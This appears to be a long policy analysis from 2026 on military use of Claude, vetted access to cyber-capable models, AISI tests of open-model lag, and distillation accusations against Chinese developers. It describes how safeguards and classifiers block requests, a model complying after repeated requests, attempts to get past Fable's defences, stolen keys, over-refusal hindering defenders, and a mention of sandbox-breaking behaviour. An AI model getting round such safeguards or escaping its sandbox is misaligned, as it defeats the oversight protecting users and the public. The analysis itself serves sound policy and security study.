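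The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though that is a short record to forecast from.

Contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work covered by the designation, but they may use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies may buy it. Anthropic had estimated that the original, wider measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Under the narrower exclusion, it still raised $81.3 billion (Adevărul's figure) when it listed its shares on 19 November.

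### Who should set limits on military use

The government's argument starts with accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can replace the head of a software company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping a veto over lawful operations. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

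Commanders need to know in advance what their equipment will do, and people can disagree about what a term such as "mass surveillance" covers. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. If each supplier wrote its own rules, an officer using several systems would have to follow a different set for each. Without those rules, the military would still be bound by the Constitution, Acts of Congress and the law of war.

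A manufacturer is often the first to learn where its product fails, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a purpose in which failure kills the wrong people. Anthropic can make this argument without knowing more about war than the Pentagon does. Amodei presented the company's limits on these grounds and said he did not want to second-guess how the Pentagon conducts operations. This reason for banning autonomous weapons should weaken as models become more reliable, but the reason for banning mass surveillance should grow stronger, because a better model can learn more from the same records.

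The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives the government discretion, because its own lawyers decide first, often in secret, what is lawful where the law is unclear. Much surveillance law also rests on the assumption that nobody has time to read everything the state may legally collect, and a capable model removes that practical limit without any change in the law. If suppliers can be excluded from other firms' work for refusing a contract term, they will be less willing to report what their products cannot safely do.

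Thayer and Judge Lin agree that Anthropic may refuse to sell and that the Pentagon may refuse to buy. It is still disputed whether a supplier can sell on conditions and what the government may do to one that insists on them. The Pentagon has a strong case for buying elsewhere, because an army should not depend on software whose terms it rejects. Its case for the designation is weaker, because it had little evidence of a risk peculiar to Anthropic. It also kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

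Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies should set the rules of access, but that is hard to apply here because the government is the user. Congress could still write both limits into law. That would answer the objection that nobody elected Anthropic and would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. Someone with a security clearance and access to the logs would have to check compliance, which Anthropic cannot do now.

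### What rival developers accepted

One company's refusal has limited effect if its competitors accept. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide AI to the department. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI accepted the same contract while claiming identical safeguards.

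Both could be true if OpenAI's safeguards are separate from the list of permitted uses. A contract that allows all lawful uses cannot forbid a lawful form of surveillance, but the model might still refuse to help, or technical measures around it might block the request. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". His remark is poor evidence of what the safeguards can do, because he was writing about a competitor that had just won the work his company had lost.

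Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Google, xAI and any other supplier can expect the same demand. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The clause on government customers

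The November 2026 usage policy allows Anthropic's contracts with certain government customers to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and the available safeguards are adequate to limit the harms the policy addresses. Without this clause, the policy's weapons ban and the ban on "battlefield management" in its surveillance rules would each rule out much ordinary defence work.

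The clause does not mention mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, and it does not list restrictions that every government contract must keep. Anthropic could therefore give up both of its remaining limits for a particular customer without changing the public policy. The clause also does not require Anthropic to publish the tailored terms. Anthropic's judgement that the safeguards are adequate is hardest to support on a classified network, where it cannot observe how anyone uses the model.

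On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, without mentioning such tailoring of its terms. Freedom Bunker quotes him as objecting that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's public policy does ban both, but according to the district court's account of the talks, the company had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions for the Pentagon.

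## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, and how soon open models follow

AI developers also relax their rules for some customers outside government. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved their models' strongest computer security abilities for users they have vetted, while everyone else gets versions with stricter safeguards. Both companies hope this will let defenders fix their software before attackers get equally capable models. How long defenders have depends largely on how soon equally capable open-weight models appear, because people who download those models can use them without anyone's approval.

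Attacking and defending software require the same skills. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Defenders search for vulnerabilities to fix them, and often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. An AI developer that blocks this work therefore obstructs defenders as well as criminals.

### What the models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 15.6 steps at best and never got past step 22, according to a summary of AISI's results in LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. In April, AISI found that a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview,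 finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later saved version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

Real attacks are harder than the tests, in which the model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*.

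Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders can check the examples Anthropic described, because the maintainers have fixed them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now.

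OpenAI's equivalent is GPT-6 Astra, which *Path to Astra* (2026) rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework for dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Because the test material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

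### Who received Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

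In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose them based on the damage an attack on their code could do. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on any one of most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

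On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes risky requests about security, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The US government then suspended all access to both with an export-control directive. It later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Users can therefore lose access to a hosted model by government order.

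The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared in November. Fable 5.2 blocks exploit writing, most biology research and penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests and Opus 5 the blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This makes false alarms less disruptive, because a student whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets an answer.

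Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. They differ only in their safeguards, so anyone who stole Fable's weights without the classifiers would have Mythos.

### Anthropic's checks on security professionals

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access for security work with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

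| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, with the US government involved in the review |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
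| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos. Only about 50 organisations had access to the model in April, but an independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for a more advanced version.

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must document its security programme, show that the team is competent, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic then knows which organisation promised to get approval, but it still cannot tell from a request to scan a network whether the owner ordered the scan.

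Applicants must also declare that they protect their accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, even Defense Access will no longer permit long-lived keys. Anyone who steals a verified customer's key would also get the lighter safeguards. The criminals associated with ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Replacing the key weekly would have shortened that period, unless they had stolen the new key too.

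The usage policy still applies to approved users. At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, along with any request whose stated purpose is malicious. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for its clients. Usually, the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never send requests to the model themselves. Without this rule, one approved firm could serve hundreds of customers whom Anthropic had never checked.

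Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data, by default for 30 days with Mythos. Some customers who already have zero data retention may continue to use it for internal work. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor requests and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained for security, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Applicants for either must prove their identity, accept limits on use and sign legal declarations. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login.

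OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models carry out advanced requests, such as developing exploits. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, compared with 2.0% for the same model through Daybreak Blue and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol's trained refusals blocked nearly all these requests on their own, so removing the classifiers made almost no difference. The test did not cover routine defensive work, for which OpenAI recommends Blue.

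OpenAI planned to allow advanced security work with Astra for a small group of testers first and for Daybreak Blue members later. Everyone else gets a model that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden security work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts, and it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

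In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among its early users, with other Daybreak Red customers to follow within weeks. By default, requests from customers' own software must come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have different weights, unlike Fable and Mythos, which share the same ones. Anyone who stole the public Astra's weights would therefore get a model that still refuses the same requests, though they could try to train the refusals away.

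### The cost to defenders

These restrictions can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on closed models blocked the company's investigators, so they turned to open-weight models, which helped to fend off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Investigators have to show a model the attacker's code and commands, which security classifiers are meant to catch. According to Shivam, in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, OpenAI was testing the attacking models with reduced refusals, so the victim worked under tighter restrictions than the attacker. Verified access solves this problem only for an organisation that has it before the attack, because even two days is a long wait for approval when an intruder is already inside the network.

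Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models often refused requests from many other defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intended. Anthropic warns that even approved users may be blocked by mistake, and that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

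Developers can block fewer harmless requests by making their classifiers more precise. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims the safeguards are as strong as before. If both claims are right, most of the earlier blocks stopped nothing dangerous. Outsiders cannot check this without a sample of the requests that Fable 5.2 now lets through.

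Verification also gives the developers power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of advantage among security firms. Anthropic's entry rules are a sensible way to exclude criminals, but they also favour established companies. A penetration testing firm with a recognised accreditation needs no further proof of its standing, while a small firm without one must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work.

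### How AISI measured the lag

AISI estimates the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

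Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, the easiest suited to people with some technical background and the hardest to experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse there than a weaker Claude model released seven months before it.

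AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has few of them. It also cannot tell, when a model stops halfway, whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI warns that the estimate covers only cyber abilities.

A larger limitation is that the method can measure the lag behind a closed model only after an open model has caught up with it. The lag of 4 to 7 months is for models from before the jump that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI does not claim that open developers will repeat that jump as quickly.

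Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied after a small number of repeated requests. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Kimi K3 and two ways of counting

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. A week later, before the weights were available, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In their tests, the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

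On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models 76%. Scores include credit for partial progress towards a working exploit. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models depends on what one counts.

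| Measure | Closed model for comparison | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| First completion of The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 3 months |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 5 months |
| Completion in at least 6 of 10 attempts | Newer Mythos checkpoint | Not yet matched |
| Code execution on ExploitBench | Leading American models | Not yet matched |

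Dating the gap by first completions makes it look small, because one good run is enough. The date also depends partly on how many attempts are made, since more attempts raise the chance of a success. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps includes its one complete run of 32, so its other nine runs averaged about 15. Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish Kimi K3, with 1 success, from Mythos Preview, with 3, though a model that succeeds 6 or 7 times is very probably better than Kimi K3.

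The average can also overstate progress. According to TechInformed, the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so half the steps are less than half the work. The five-month estimate is approximate because the figure for Opus 4.6 is second-hand and comes from an earlier round of tests.

The better measure for a defender depends on how closely the network is monitored. If failed attempts raise no alarm, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, and would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has directed it and given it access. Where failed attempts alert a security team, average performance matters more, because the attacker may get only one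 or two chances.

The comparison also exaggerates the difference between the American models and Kimi K3 for an unverified user. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot has since published the model's 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, but a criminal could rent enough machines.

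A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable. None of these scores apply to its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether defenders used the time

Neither company claims that restricting access will keep these abilities from others for long. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some could release them without safeguards. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone. This argument holds only if defenders with access fix a good share of the flaws in that time.

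By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious or critical security flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities. Firefox has become harder to attack, but a better model could still find flaws in it after an expert team had searched it repeatedly.

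Repairs have been slower. By June, Anthropic saw the main obstacle as checking, reporting and fixing flaws, no longer finding them. If defenders could fix 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws each month, an invented rate, a four-month lead would leave 6,000 open and a seven-month lead would leave 3,000. Doubling the repair rate would leave 2,000 open after four months, so it would help more than adding three months to the lead.

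According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company's project to help volunteers maintain open-source software identified 1,885 issues in 65 programs and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. Accepted patches equal about 24% of the issues, but the share of real flaws repaired is probably higher because some of the other issues may be harmless or mistaken.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped write exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Reports differ on what has been patched. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays one report that the owners had patched them all and another that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". International Business Times Australia mentions only 304 critical findings that OpenAI disclosed with proposed patches, and notes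 that little independent verification exists. A patch protects only the people who install it, and none of these figures show how many machines run the repaired software.

Some defenders got their head start much later than others. Large technology companies had Mythos Preview in April. By November, about seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI was offering $1 billion in subsidised access to local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others with small budgets. Seven months is also AISI's longest estimate of how far open models currently lag. Organisations that start this late may still be repairing their systems when open models reach the level of Mythos Preview.

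Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. A restricted start was reasonable for Mythos Preview, because releasing it to everybody in April would have helped attackers before defenders had fixed any vulnerabilities. The case for restricting an ability weakens once an open model offers it too. Lifting the restriction then adds less risk, and keeping it still obstructs honest users who have not been through verification. Some added risk remains while the closed model is much more reliable, as the best closed models were on The Last Ones. Developers could use tests like AISI's to decide which requests no longer need verified access. Based on the July results, they would keep the restriction on browser exploits, where Kimi K3 never achieved code execution, and relax it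 first for the simpler tasks on which open models already do well.

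## Unauthorised copies through distillation and theft

Developers of open-weight models can catch up with closed models partly through distillation, which means training on the closed models' answers. Anthropic has accused at least seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and a White House adviser has accused Moonshot of using Fable to build Kimi K3. The original weights stay on the developer's servers during distillation, but a thief who copied them would get the whole model, including the abilities that the developer's classifiers block.

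### How distillation copies an ability

The developer of the new model, or "student", first writes a large set of prompts that call for the abilities it wants. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and keeps the best answers. It then trains the student to reproduce each answer token by token. If the prompt is x and the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the sum

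−[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability the student gives each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. A token that the student thought 10% likely adds 2.3 to the sum, while one that it thought 90% likely adds only 0.1. Over many examples, the student comes to answer as the teacher would, and to some extent this carries over to new prompts.

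The student must already be a capable model, because distillation mainly helps with post-training. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who distinguishes post-training, which refines a model's basic abilities, from pretraining, which builds them using a great deal of computing power.

The teacher model can also mark the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, so reliable scoring is valuable even if the teacher never supplies an answer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude this way.

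The teacher's usage policy binds only people who use the teacher, and its classifiers and account monitoring stay on the teacher's servers. The student learns the teacher's refusals only if its developer includes them in the training examples, and a developer that wants a helpful model has reason to discard them. Anthropic therefore warns that models distilled without permission can spread dangerous abilities without its safeguards. This warning is most convincing for general skills such as programming, which attackers can also use, and less so for abilities that Claude's classifiers block, because a blocked answer cannot become a training example.

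### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused Alibaba too in June. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September report also named Z.AI, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
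|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| Z.AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

In the campaigns Anthropic described in February, MiniMax concentrated on programming and tool use. Moonshot sought these too, along with data analysis, image recognition and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek sought reasoning on many subjects. It also had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

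Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers switch to new models too, but Anthropic found that the campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans.

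Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the accused companies and supports American controls on chip exports. It argues that Chinese developers' progress looks like evidence against those controls only because people overlook distillation. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three accused companies had replied publicly.

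The September total was nearly 200 million exchanges, about twelve times February's, but some of the increase may come from better detection. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers the June accusation against Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. That overlaps with the period covered by the September figure, so the two figures should not be added together.

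The American government has made similar accusations. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies, including all those in the table, MeriTalk reported. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies' support strengthens Anthropic's case, though they may have relied partly on what the American developers told them.

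Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing about 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that some of the exchanges Anthropic examined contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies. If Anthropic is right, customers who agreed to share data with Moonshot were also sharing it with an American company, perhaps without knowing.

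### Whether Moonshot copied Fable

About a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop the model. According to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*, he said the company had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and had obtained advanced Nvidia servers covered by American export controls. CyberScoop reported that he did not explain how the government knew about the distillation.

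Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, since American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The ministry's statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, also mentions the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases.

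The dates support the ministry's point. Fable became public on 9 June, 37 days before K3, and the US government suspended access to it for part of that time. Five weeks is almost certainly too short to build a model of K3's size around Fable's answers. It could be long enough for a late round of post-training, but then most of K3's ability would have come from elsewhere, possibly including older Claude models.

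Anthropic's evidence also suggests that Moonshot used older models. According to Infobae, most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to Opus. Anthropic said in September that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and the attempt to distil Fable that Infobae describes was Z.AI's. Anthropic publishes only selected cases, so Moonshot may still have used Fable.

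Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model trained on Claude's answers could learn to do this, but so could one trained on web pages containing conversations with Claude. Greenblatt did his analysis before Moonshot published the weights, so some of the answers may have come from Claude itself if Moonshot was passing some requests to it. Repeating the analysis on the published weights would rule this out.

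Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the US claim of IP theft and pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Later reporting supports the broader claim that Moonshot relied on distillation. In November, people familiar with the company told Reuters that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to use, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary. The sources were anonymous, but the switch they described suggests that Moonshot had been distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it probably did train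 on Claude's answers. The public evidence does not show whether it used Fable for K3 or how much of K3's ability came from any American model.

### What K3's exploit scores reveal

K3 did well on general tests but was far behind the leading American models at writing browser exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Because Claude's classifiers block advanced attack requests, a collection of its answers would contain plenty of programming but hardly any exploits. A student model trained on them could approach Claude at programming and still be poor at writing exploits.

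Z.AI's experience supports part of this explanation. Infobae reports that Z.AI tried to extract Fable's security abilities but turned to Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences harder to get past. Strong safeguards can therefore keep an ability out of the data a distiller collects.

But K3 could have the same weakness without any distillation. Chinese models have trailed American ones in CAISI's security tests since early 2025, so K3's weakness may be part of that wider gap. Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on security work.

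Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If an exploit takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12%. Two models can therefore perform similarly on short programming tasks and very differently on exploits, even if they learned both skills in the same way.

The Decoder also notes that the public has little access to the abilities that AISI and CAISI measured in the American models with safeguards off. This explains why Moonshot would have found those abilities hard to copy, but it is not evidence that Moonshot copied other abilities.

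The scores are therefore only weak evidence of distillation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that K3 was largely a product of distillation. If weak exploit scores have a 90% chance of appearing with distillation and a 70% chance without it, seeing them raises that estimate to about 56%. These percentages are invented, but any estimate has to account for earlier Chinese models being behind too.

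A better test would compare K3 with an older American model that matches it in general programming. If the older model were much better at exploits with its safeguards off, K3's general lag could not explain the difference. Testers could then look at other subjects that Claude's classifiers block, such as advanced biology. Weakness in all of them would be stronger evidence of distillation than weakness in security alone.

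### Defences and their costs

Anthropic and OpenAI generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models without permission. This gives them grounds to close an account, but a contract does little to deter a foreign company that uses false names. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions if the government finds that distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. In July, officials were also discussing whether to add Moonshot to the entity list, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, but Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* described the talks as preliminary.

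Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. As in the biology cases, the restriction lets the company close an account without proving what the user intended. It also shuts out honest users in China. Some of them turn to unauthorised resellers, whose mixed traffic makes distillation harder to spot.

Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to open fraudulent accounts. The extra checks affect students and small firms, which may have less paperwork than large companies to prove who they are.

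Detection depends on patterns across many accounts. In the February cases, accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, and a single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of similar prompts focused on a few abilities useful for training. A law firm that asks Claude to summarise 50,000 contracts also sends similar prompts, so some honest customers will look suspicious. Investigators need stored records to distinguish these customers from copiers, which conflicts with zero data retention. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Insider.

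Developers can also hide or shorten the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. This reasoning is valuable for training because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. VOA reported that OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. But hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to find where an answer went wrong.

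Anthropic is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. This will be difficult, because an answer that solves a customer's problem is usually also a good training example.

In July, Uren predicted that the United States would not defeat distillation. By November, the defences seemed to be having some effect. A person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that the defences had contributed to delays in its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, in force since 19 November, could delay the model further, which will make it harder to tell how much effect the defences alone have. If Moonshot did switch to Google's and Meta's models, stronger defences at two companies also moved some of the distillation to other companies.

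### Distillation with permission

Distillation is also an ordinary part of AI development. Large developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Kratsios has said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation.

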